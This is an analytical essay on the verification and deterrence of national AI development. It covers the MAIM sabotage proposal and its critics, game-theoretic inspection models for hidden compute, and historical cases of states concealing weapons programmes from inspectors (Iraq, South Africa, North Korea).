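In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed deterrence based on this kind of preventive attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because the state would see a threat to its survival whether or not the rival kept control of the system. If every major power expects such sabotage, none should try for sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

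Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors doubt that a state could escape by putting its data centres deep underground, because building them would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that governments do not have to rely on spies alone to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

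The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds no such restraint in a race to build artificial general intelligence. A player cannot reduce the chance of a catastrophe by waiting, so the expected damage does not affect its decision to go ahead. Sabotage would add a penalty for racing. A leading state could also try to avoid a preventive conflict by reassuring its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models four kinds of costly signal it might use to do so, such as tying its own hands.

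Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, but the algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost considerably less than its American rivals. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. Spying can itself escalate tensions, because access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods.

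Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and attack. He also fears that it might miss a breakthrough and never respond. He adds that a state under threat of sabotage would rationally spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was. This incentive is similar to the incentive to hide before inspections, but the state would be hiding from saboteurs rather than inspectors.

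Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. To reduce the danger, they propose inspections and clearer warnings before each step of escalation, among other measures. They argue that "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, would clearly justify sabotage. They write that most projections place superintelligence months to years after recursion begins, which would leave rivals time to act.

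The first part of the reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Arnold's point. Bad information may make every race dangerous, but anyone defending a policy of attacking based on that information still has to show that the policy reduces the danger. Inspections might reduce it, but they would have to come first, and the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to limit what inspectors learn.

### Would the threat stop a project or drive it underground?

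Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argued that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project, since it would lose roughly the same thing by giving the project up. In the inspection game, if a successful project is worth 10 and sabotage costs its owner only 1 in wasted money, the chance of sabotage must exceed 10/11, or 91 per cent, to deter the state. With a penalty of 20, the chance need only exceed a third. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would do more than wreck the project.

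Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by fortifying its data centres. They also doubt that a state would, in practice, keep racing against such a response. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is less confident. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether a lead of a few months, roughly the gap between the United States and China, could become decisive.

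None of these answers covers a state that responds by building a smaller project in secret. Suppose an open project would be worth 100 and a covert one only 30, because it has fewer chips. Either project would cost 15.

| Chance the open project survives | Chance the covert project survives | Net value, open | Net value, covert | The state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 35 | 6 | Build openly |
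| 10% | 70% | −5 | 6 | Build in secret |
| 10% | 40% | −5 | −3 | Give up |

A stronger threat against visible data centres leads the state to switch from building openly to running small hidden projects. The state gives up only if rivals are also good at finding these projects.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would say that 30 is too generous, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to conceal. That argument is strong for the biggest projects but weaker for a site with 5,000 chips, whose electricity use could pass for a factory's. Progress also may not fall in proportion to the number of chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, a secret project with a twentieth of a country's research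 compute would move at about 22 per cent of the full pace. Gan did not estimate the exponent of one half used in this calculation, and a covert project might be too small for frontier training. But if the assumption is roughly right, a small hidden stock would allow more progress than its share of the chips suggests.

The threat of sabotage probably deters projects that are too large to hide and makes small secret ones more attractive. It also makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off worse, because handing over a list of data centres is more dangerous when the government receiving it has said it is ready to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a facility complies. This would protect the code, but the other side would still learn where the facility was.

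### Which models include a notice period

To hide a stock from an inspection regime, a state needs time before inspections begin and a way to keep inspectors from finding the stock once they arrive, and none of these models includes both.

| Model | When the state makes its secret choice | Notice period before inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inspection games | When inspectors can already check | No |
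| Coe and Vaynman | Each period, after it opens or closes itself to monitoring | No |
| Debs and Monteiro | Before its adversary decides whether to attack | No |
| Baliga and Sjöström | After it hears a demand for inspections | Yes, but with no set length |
| Jelnov and colleagues | When it decides whether to open its facilities | No |
| Gan | During an agreed pause | No |

In Coe and Vaynman's game, a state cannot have secret weapons when it enters a deal, because everyone learns immediately when its arming succeeds. MAIM has no inspection date, although its proponents hope that inspections will follow.

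Gan's model comes closest to an AI agreement. Two countries pause frontier development, and each can then advance in secret while the other pays for monitoring. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that started cheating later would catch up faster. In the example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years later. As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months this costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The scenario is invented, and the model takes each country's starting compute and capability as given. If the follower had secretly built up as much compute as the leader before the pause, it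 would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Only Baliga and Sjöström let the prospect of inspections change what a state does before inspectors arrive. In one version of their game, the big power can send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, before the small power decides whether to invest in weapons. The small power always invests after a tough message but may not after a conciliatory one. Notice of inspections therefore leads to more arming, but the motive is almost the opposite of the motive for hiding chips. The small power wants weapons to show the inspectors, because the big power's opportunists would attack if the inspectors found none.

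## Iraq, 1990 to 2003

In 1991 Iraq hid most of its nuclear weapons programme and all of its biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors. It then secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, and spent the next twelve years unable to prove it. Researchers can study how Iraq's leaders made many of these decisions because President Saddam Hussein recorded meetings with his advisers and the forces that invaded in 2003 captured the recordings. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, describes what such sources reveal in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) and in a lecture on the same research, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023).

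### The crash programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in June 1981, Saddam made the nuclear weapons effort secret (Pauly 2025, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, in *The Art of Coercion*). Some of the secret work began at Tuwaitha itself, while the IAEA was visiting the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the agency, compared the IAEA of that time to "a beat cop with a blindfold". By early 1991 the effort employed several thousand people, according to the nuclear chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

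The programme's main task was to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the lighter isotope, the one that sustains a chain reaction. Iraq's preferred method used large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, so that the lighter isotope curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. When the programme ended, the plant at Tarmiya had made only micrograms of enriched uranium, and a separate group had one centrifuge running on a test stand.

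After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the minister in charge of weapons production, ordered engineers to build a bomb within six months. The secret plants could not supply the uranium in time, so the engineers planned to take the reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group thought this would have produced enough uranium for one weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, published in 1998, estimated one or two weapons, in 1991 at the earliest.

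The plan was to divert fuel from a declared stock. The IAEA would have discovered the missing fuel at its next count, so the plan made sense only if Iraq expected to have its bomb by then or no longer cared whether anyone noticed. The engineers had neither a working set of centrifuges nor a finished weapon design when American bombing began in January 1991.

### Fifteen days to declare

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, passed on 3 April 1991, set the ceasefire terms. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything in its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and of its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors would check the declaration and could choose further sites themselves. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including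 oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

Iraq had only fifteen days, compared with the four years that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave its first signatories. But it did not need long, because most of what it wanted to conceal was already hidden, and in April it only had to leave it off the list. It had spent years keeping its enrichment plants secret from Israel and the IAEA. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had also dispersed biological and chemical bombs and missile warheads around the country before the bombing began.

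Iraq's weapons scientists advised against this, telling Kamel that nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees and large buildings from inspectors who could go anywhere. Kamel considered everything from full cooperation to none and decided that Iraq would admit only what the outside world already knew. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," he told Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the main enrichment programme and was preparing the nuclear declaration. Iraq declared its safeguarded reactor fuel and part of its chemical and missile programmes. It declared no nuclear or biological weapons programme.

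Saddam seems at first to have wanted to keep the capability. Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge work, recalled an order to resume it immediately after the war. Saddam soon changed his mind because he feared another attack. The same fear was a reason to keep quiet, since Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. The leadership also did not expect to have to keep the secret for long. It thought inspections would last only months, and Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most.

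### Trucks and documents

At the end of May 1991, after a first IAEA team had visited, Kamel ordered staff to gather all documents and equipment that pointed to violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and hide them in various places. A senior scientist was to keep at least one set of the nuclear documents. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up cover stories for so many large facilities.

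The inspectors feared that Iraq had removed and hidden the reactor fuel, and they suspected a secret centrifuge project. They had little information about secret work, and it came from national governments, which passed on edited versions, according to the IAEA's *Bulletin*. Then in June a team under David Kay, one of the first inspectors to arrive, found and photographed a convoy of some 85 trucks leaving a military base. The trucks were carrying large pieces of enrichment equipment that had no plausible civilian use.

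A UN delegation flew to Baghdad. Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis a way out by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution and thought they did not have to declare enrichment equipment. They replied that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. Within days they admitted to a large enrichment effort, and later that year they dug up large quantities of equipment and delivered it for destruction.

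Two further inspections, between 22 September and 22 October, produced a large cache of documents on Petrochemical Project 3, the code name for Jafar's programme. According to an IAEA report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraqi officials took most of them back by force on 23 September, kept them for about six hours and removed some. Iraqis also tried to stop the inspectors from leaving a site with sensitive papers, in what became known as the parking lot incident. The documents the inspectors got out still gave them a comprehensive picture of the project.

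Iraq still seldom admitted anything until inspectors produced evidence, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat". In 1991 it acknowledged its planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and its weapons research centre at Al-Atheer only after inspectors had produced evidence of them. Meanwhile, Obeidi had orders to strip and rebuild the real centrifuge laboratory, at Rashdiya, so that it would hold no traces of enriched uranium.

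### Weapons destroyed without records

By the summer of 1991 Iraq still had undeclared biological weapons, missiles and thousands of chemical weapons, and the inspections were much more thorough than it had expected. In July Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of these weapons in secret. Iraqi units burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. The CIA later concluded that Iraq was trying to make its false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense" by destroying the weapons it had not declared.

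On 15 August 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything related to its banned weapons (*U.N. Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs*, 1991), but much of the evidence was already gone.

When Iraq began to reveal the destruction in 1992, it could not prove how much it had destroyed. Suppose a state says it made 1,000 shells and destroyed them all, but inspectors find the remains of only 700. The other 300 may have burned beyond recognition, or they may be in a warehouse. Even if inspectors found the remains of all 1,000, the state could have made more shells than it declared. A log of serial numbers made at the time or an outside witness would have helped, but Iraq had destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed its account and had kept the inspectors away.

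Iraq withheld some surviving records because they would have revealed other secrets. Papers on the destruction of its Scud missile propellant, for example, would have shown that Iraq had made its own oxidiser. The security services had carried out much of the destruction and had also worked closely with the biological programme, which had tested weapons on political prisoners. A full account would have implicated them, and senior officials, who talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials, were unwilling to give one. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, later said that destroying the weapons secretly had damaged Iraq as much as invading Kuwait.

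Iraq's reactor fuel caused much less trouble, because the IAEA had counted it before the war. Iraq gave up the last of it in 1994. By 1998 the IAEA could report that all weapon-usable nuclear material had left the country and that it saw no sign Iraq could still make more in meaningful quantities. It still warned that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country contains no easily hidden items. One example is a fireset, the electronics that set off a bomb's detonators. Iraqi scientists had finished one and begun a second before the war. Someone dug one out of the rubble at Al-Atheer in 1996 or 1997, but the Iraq Survey Group never established what happened to the other.

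### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer calls Iraq's predicament the cheater's dilemma. Each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been false, which angered the Security Council and made it less likely to lift sanctions. Continued denial sustained suspicion, which also kept the sanctions in place. Resolution 687 did not make sanctions relief automatic. The Council, whose members included states that had just fought a war against Iraq, had to agree that Iraq had done enough.

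A simple example shows why a government in this position would admit only what inspectors had already found. Suppose that admitting a hidden programme brings a penalty of 20 units, while staying silent brings a penalty of 30 if inspectors uncover it and none if they don't. Silence is better as long as the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. Once the inspectors have photographs, discovery is certain and admission brings the smaller penalty. If admission also reliably earned sanctions relief worth 15 units, its net penalty would fall to 5, and silence would be better only if the chance of discovery were below one-sixth.

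In May 1995, with UNSCOM closing in on the biological programme, Saddam's advisers argued over whether to admit it. Aziz wanted to, since an admission would help France and Russia argue for easing the sanctions. Kamel objected that Iraq had concealed its biological weapons within its declarations on chemical ones, so admitting to them would reopen every file. In July they settled on a compromise that few people could have believed. Iraq would say that it had produced biological agents in quantity but had never put them into weapons.

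A few weeks later, in early August, Kamel fell out with Saddam's family and fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about the biological warheads, an illicit purchasing network in Europe and the 1990 crash programme, which had stayed secret for five years. Saddam's officials listed everything Kamel knew and decided to admit all of it. They packed documents, microfiches, computer disks and some centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The IAEA recorded that a visiting delegation received the cache on 20 August.

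The CIA judged in 2004 that Iraq's release of the chicken farm documents had been a genuine attempt to admit what it had hidden while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, the documents revealed things that nobody had suspected, so foreign governments concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding weapons and was probably hiding more. Jafar later said of the whole course of events that "one cover-up led to another, and another" (Gudrun Harrer's history of the inspections, quoted in Milan, 2020, *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*).

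The dilemma explains Iraq's behaviour from 1992 onwards better than it explains the first lie. In April 1991 Iraq had not yet deceived UNSCOM. Telling the truth would have meant admitting a serious breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iraq's own scientists thought this safer than concealment. At that stage, the wish to save some of the programmes probably mattered more than the dilemma. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was mainly trying to preserve its options, which was reasonable given what was then known. The mistake was to keep that judgement after the motive had changed. Obeidi himself at first saw the cover-ups as a way to keep the programme alive, but by 1993 he saw them more as a reaction to foreign pressure. The CIA's review of January 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed analysts for failing to look at Iraq's deceptions from an Iraqi point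 of view.

Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraq's internal disorder and too little on the United States, which never convinced Saddam that compliance would end the sanctions. There is good evidence for this view. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. Saddam told his advisers that he could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes that December.

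Iraq's internal disorder also mattered. When inspectors returned in November 2002, Saddam's government had decided to give them whatever they asked for, but some of its own staff refused to cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with officials to believe that the order was genuine. Others were too cautious. The new declaration ran to thousands of pages, but the officials who wrote it left out some facts that Iraq had declared years earlier, because they feared giving anyone an excuse for war. Guards were told never to mention nerve gas, although Iraq had none, and such precautions looked to the inspectors like an attempt to clean up the sites. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Debs and Monteiro use this case to show how a state may attack on suspicion alone.

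### What happened to the scientists

Saddam was more willing to give up equipment than to lose scientists. He told advisers as early as 1991 that he wanted the nuclear scientists fully employed, and he instructed the directors of state companies to stop key scientists from leaving the country. His secretary recalled that he told the scientists to "preserve plans in their minds". Aziz understood this as a security measure, since inspectors could not seize what the scientists remembered. The instruction is hard to reconcile with Kamel's order to keep a full set of papers, and Saddam and Kamel may have wanted different things.

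From about 1992 the government moved many of its nuclear scientists to the Military Industrial Commission, which ran Iraq's arms factories, and gave them related work that kept some of their skills in use. Others stayed at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission or went to universities, where managers had set up some of the old laboratories in 1991. Two of the later projects, an electromagnetic gun and a copper vapour laser, could have helped a revived bomb programme, though the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that this was their purpose.

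Iraq found it harder to keep its scientists as sanctions impoverished the country. One former scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that many colleagues left the atomic energy commission in 1999 because conditions were poor, and that Saddam intervened personally. Scientists at both commissions got large pay rises in the late 1990s.

After the invasion, senior Iraqis told the Survey Group that they had assumed Saddam would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. Two scientists said that in 1993 Kamel had promised a large audience of weapons researchers that their programmes would resume and expand when the inspectors left. Jafar also expected a restart, though he had never heard Saddam say there would be one, and he thought the only step Iraq ever took towards it was keeping the scientists. Many of these witnesses were prisoners with reasons to please their questioners or protect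 themselves, so their claims about Saddam's intentions deserve some caution. Their statements about their own work are stronger evidence, because the Survey Group could check them against captured documents and site visits. It found no concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991 and judged that the scientists' expertise had decayed.

The interviews also showed that some people had hidden material without orders. Two scientists from the enrichment programme had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to start again. Braut-Hegghammer found that others had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens, some hoping to profit from them and some waiting for a change of regime. Even an honest declaration by Saddam's government in 2002 would have been incomplete, because he could not have known about everything that was hidden.

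### How much stayed hidden, and for how long

Nearly everything Iraq concealed was already secret before the first inspector arrived. After inspections began, Iraq moved, buried and destroyed items, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had secretly rebuilt a nuclear weapons programme.

| What Iraq left out in April 1991 | How it came to light | Time hidden after the declaration |
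|---|---|---|
| Magnetic enrichment plants and equipment | Inspectors photographed the trucks | About 3 months |
| Nuclear weapon design | Inspectors found documents | About 5 months |
| Many chemical weapons and missiles | Iraq admitted destroying them | About a year |
| Biological weapons | UNSCOM's evidence, then Kamel's defection | Over 4 years |
| The 1990 crash programme | Kamel's defection | Over 4 years |
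| Centrifuge documents and parts that scientists kept | Searches and interviews after the invasion | About 12 years |

Size explains much of the order in which these items were discovered. The magnets filled a convoy, and Iraq was moving them while inspectors were in the country. The crash programme had used fuel that stayed on the declared list, so it left little evidence except paper and the memories of those involved, and it took a defector to reveal it. A few thousand AI chips would be easier to hide than an enrichment plant because they take up far less room, but they couldn't be used while buried in a box under a garden.

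Iraq gained very little from secrecy, because it could not run its enrichment equipment under inspection or replace what it lost under sanctions. The last secrets to be revealed were mostly records of work that had stopped in 1991. Iraq is in some ways an easy case, because it had just lost a war and had to admit inspectors who could go anywhere. The United States or China would enter an agreement voluntarily and would be very unlikely to accept such terms.

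Iraq's experience also shows a limitation of the two-state model, which attaches no penalty to an honest declaration. In April 1991, an honest declaration would have required Iraq to admit breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty to governments that had just been bombing it. If honesty carries a penalty of 5 units, hiding becomes more attractive by the same amount, and in the first numerical example even a 50 per cent chance of inspectors finding the stock would no longer deter the state from hiding it. A government that had bought AI chips through smugglers would have a similar problem on the entry date, which is one argument for offering an amnesty for corrected declarations.

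## South Africa and North Korea: two first declarations compared

South Africa and North Korea gave the IAEA their first lists of nuclear material about six months apart. Both did so under a standard safeguards agreement, the contract that gives inspectors their rights, and unlike Iraq, neither had just lost a war. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then declared the uranium from them. North Korea declared a little plutonium and almost certainly hid some more.

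| | South Africa | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the treaty | 10 July 1991 | December 1985 |
| Safeguards agreement took effect | 16 September 1991 | 10 April 1992 |
| Initial declaration | 30 October 1991 | 4 May 1992 |
| Bomb-usable material declared | Over 800 kg of enriched uranium | About 90 g of plutonium |
| What it left out | Its past weapons programme | Other plutonium work and two suspected waste sites |

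### Disarming before entry

By late 1989 South Africa had six finished nuclear devices and the uranium core for a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The government had wanted them because it feared Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola. In a crisis, it planned to reveal them privately to the United States or another major power, hoping to get outside help.

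F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when the Cold War was ending and Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops. He told parliament in 1993 that the nuclear deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, dates the written order to 26 February 1990. Staff began taking the first device apart that July. The last of the uranium left Armscor, the state arms company, on the night of 5 September 1991, eleven days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

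South Africa chose its own entry date and disarmed in order to join, not because inspectors were coming anyway. Disarming still took about 18 months from the written order. If South Africa had been given fifteen days to declare everything, as Iraq was, it would have had to list working bombs. A long notice period therefore helps states that want to get rid of weapons safely as well as those that want to hide them.

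South Africa's declaration of October 1991 listed the uranium but did not mention that it had been in bombs. Stumpf argues that this broke no rule, because the treaty covers only what a state has from the day it joins. The government also feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to a 1994 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, reposted by France Génocide Tutsi.

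South African officials also misled inspectors in person. In 1992 inspectors asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on its floor. Officials told them that the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site. That was literally true, since South Africa had dug two test shafts there but never used them. In 1987 it had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts, so the inspectors were probably standing on top of it.

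### Reconstructing fifteen years of production

To check completeness, the inspectors had to estimate how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. All of it came from one pilot plant, which split natural uranium into an enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted waste, known as tails. The uranium-235 that went in must equal the uranium-235 that came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails

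The operators had measured the product carefully but barely measured the tails, which they thought were nearly worthless. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) reports that the plant left about 370,000 kg of tails, of which 0.456 per cent was uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. The tails therefore held about 1,690 kg of uranium-235, with a standard error of 263 kg. At two standard errors, the usual margin for 95 per cent confidence, the uncertainty was 526 kg.

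That margin is enough for about eleven South African bombs. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the seven cores contained 385 kg of highly enriched uranium, with about 48 kg of uranium-235 in each. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation said publicly that the margin was over five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the declared stock was 88 to 105 kg short of what the balance implied, or about two bombs' worth.

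The inspectors therefore tried instead to work out how much the plant could have made. They used records of which stages were running, when the plant had shut down, how much material it lost to chemical reactions and, from 1980, how much electricity it consumed. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept about fifteen years' worth. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall that agencies in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink to check that the records were authentic. The inspector who reconstructed the plant's output by hand calculator told PNNL that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own. He also said that he would have had no chance without the plant's former staff, who explained what had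 gone wrong in it and when.

In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's capacity matched the declaration. It said it had substantially reduced the discrepancy but gave no figure, so the size of the remaining uncertainty is not public. A separate discrepancy at a larger plant that made reactor fuel was still unresolved. Over the following years, inspectors and South African staff measured the uranium in thousands of waste drums. By Albright's account, this added relatively small amounts to the declared stock. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA did not include South Africa among the states where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities until its safeguards statement for 2010.

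### The disclosure of March 1993

De Klerk revealed the weapons programme in a speech on 24 March 1993. He complained that some countries still accused South Africa of hiding enriched uranium, and that this was harming its nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, described the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny. The inspectors had already guessed that the programme existed. One of them told PNNL that South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for, and that the IAEA would have had to disclose this if de Klerk had not.

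The government had ordered the programme's documents destroyed on 17 March and finished the job on the 23rd, the day before the speech. Unlike Iraq, South Africa had kept the papers that mattered most for accounting, including logs of how each bomb was built and records of every transfer of highly enriched uranium to and from Armscor. De Klerk's government had also appointed a retired physics professor to audit the dismantling as it happened. Inspectors interviewed the main staff, matched serial numbers on surviving parts to the logs, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. They could not reach the same conclusion about natural and depleted uranium because nobody had recorded how much the programme used.

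### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea had more than six years between joining the treaty and the entry date. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once at its main plant in Yongbyon, in 1990, and officials said the fuel came from a few damaged rods. This chemical separation is called reprocessing, and each round is called a campaign.

Plutonium carries a record of when somebody separated it. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. After t years:

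americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, all the samples would have shown about 10 per cent in mid-1992. The samples differed, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according to IPPNW (2023), an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons. North Korea denied this.

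The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes a second problem. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in spent fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so the plutonium and liquid waste from one reprocessing campaign should match each other and the reactor's operating history. The samples that North Korea provided from its declared material did not match each other or the operating history. These inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, about two months after the declaration.

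But the inspectors could not work out from these ratios how much plutonium was missing, because a gram and a kilogram separated on the same day have the same ratio. The IAEA could say only that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms", and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. To measure the amount, inspectors needed to sample the waste from the other campaigns. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the type that usually store such waste, which North Korea had tried to disguise, according to the United Nations.

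In September 1992 inspectors briefly visited one of these sites and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return, saying that the site was military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested access to both sites under its special inspection powers. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed most of the remaining evidence of the reactor's history.

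South Africa made its disclosure twelve days after North Korea's withdrawal notice. Down To Earth's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards* (1993) reported that the disclosure lent weight to complaints that the IAEA treated some countries more leniently than others. The complaint has some force, since South African officials had misled inspectors at Vastrap. The amounts of material in doubt were also similar. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and South Africa's discrepancy had been equivalent to about two. But the two countries gave inspectors different access. South Africa let them go wherever they asked and keep investigating until the discrepancy shrank, whereas North Korea stopped them when they could have measured the discrepancy there.

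### Why the two governments chose differently

The change in security threats explains well why South Africa gave up its bombs, but not why it kept the past programme secret for three years after deciding that it no longer needed them. Once Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the bombs had no obvious use, and in the two-state model a hidden stock with no value is never worth keeping. North Korea still faced the United States and South Korea and was losing Soviet support, but its situation had improved in some ways just before its declaration. The United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two allies had called off their 1992 joint exercise. If threats alone decided the matter, North Korea should have been more honest than usual that spring.

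Domestic politics also differed. De Klerk was dismantling apartheid, and a government that expected to share or lose power had little reason to preserve a secret arsenal for its successors. Kim Il Sung had no plans to share or give up power. But South Africa changed its policy more than four years before the 1994 election, under the party that had built the bombs, and an earlier government had already capped the programme at seven devices in 1985.

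Both governments could expect rewards for joining, but different ones. South Africa got its seat back at the IAEA's General Conference, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions. Stumpf says that officials saw no point in joining in the 1980s because apartheid would have kept the country isolated anyway. North Korea had less trade to gain, and its benefits, such as the cancelled exercise, came when it accepted inspections, without proof that its declaration was honest. After inspectors caught it, its threat to leave led to a 1994 deal that promised fuel oil and two power reactors. In the model's terms, detection was almost certain and quick, but the penalty was small. North Korea could hardly have counted on such a deal in May 1992, though, so the deal doesn't explain the original lie.

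North Korea may have misjudged the inspectors. The IAEA had mostly checked what states declared until Iraq's secret programme embarrassed it, and North Korean officials may not have known how much a small sample could reveal. This would explain why North Korea made a false declaration that inspectors discredited in two months. It does not explain South Africa's honesty, because South Africa had the better opportunity to cheat. It could probably have kept back enough uranium for a bomb or two within the measurement error for its enrichment tails, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

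How much each government still wanted a bomb is probably the best single explanation for how honest its first declaration was. North Korea's misjudgement probably also explains why it hid its plutonium so badly. Two cases are too few to separate the causes with much confidence, because nearly all the changes that favoured honesty in South Africa happened at about the same time.

### Do chips carry a record of their past?

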